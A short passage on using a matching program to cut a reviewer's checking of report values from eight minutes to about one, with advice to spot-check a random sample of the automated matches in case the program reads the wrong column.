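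If the program can match 35 of the 40 values in a report, the reviewer only has to look up the other five, which takes about one minute instead of the eight needed for all 40. The team should spend some of the saved time checking a random sample of the 35 matches, because a program that reads the wrong column will report a match every time.
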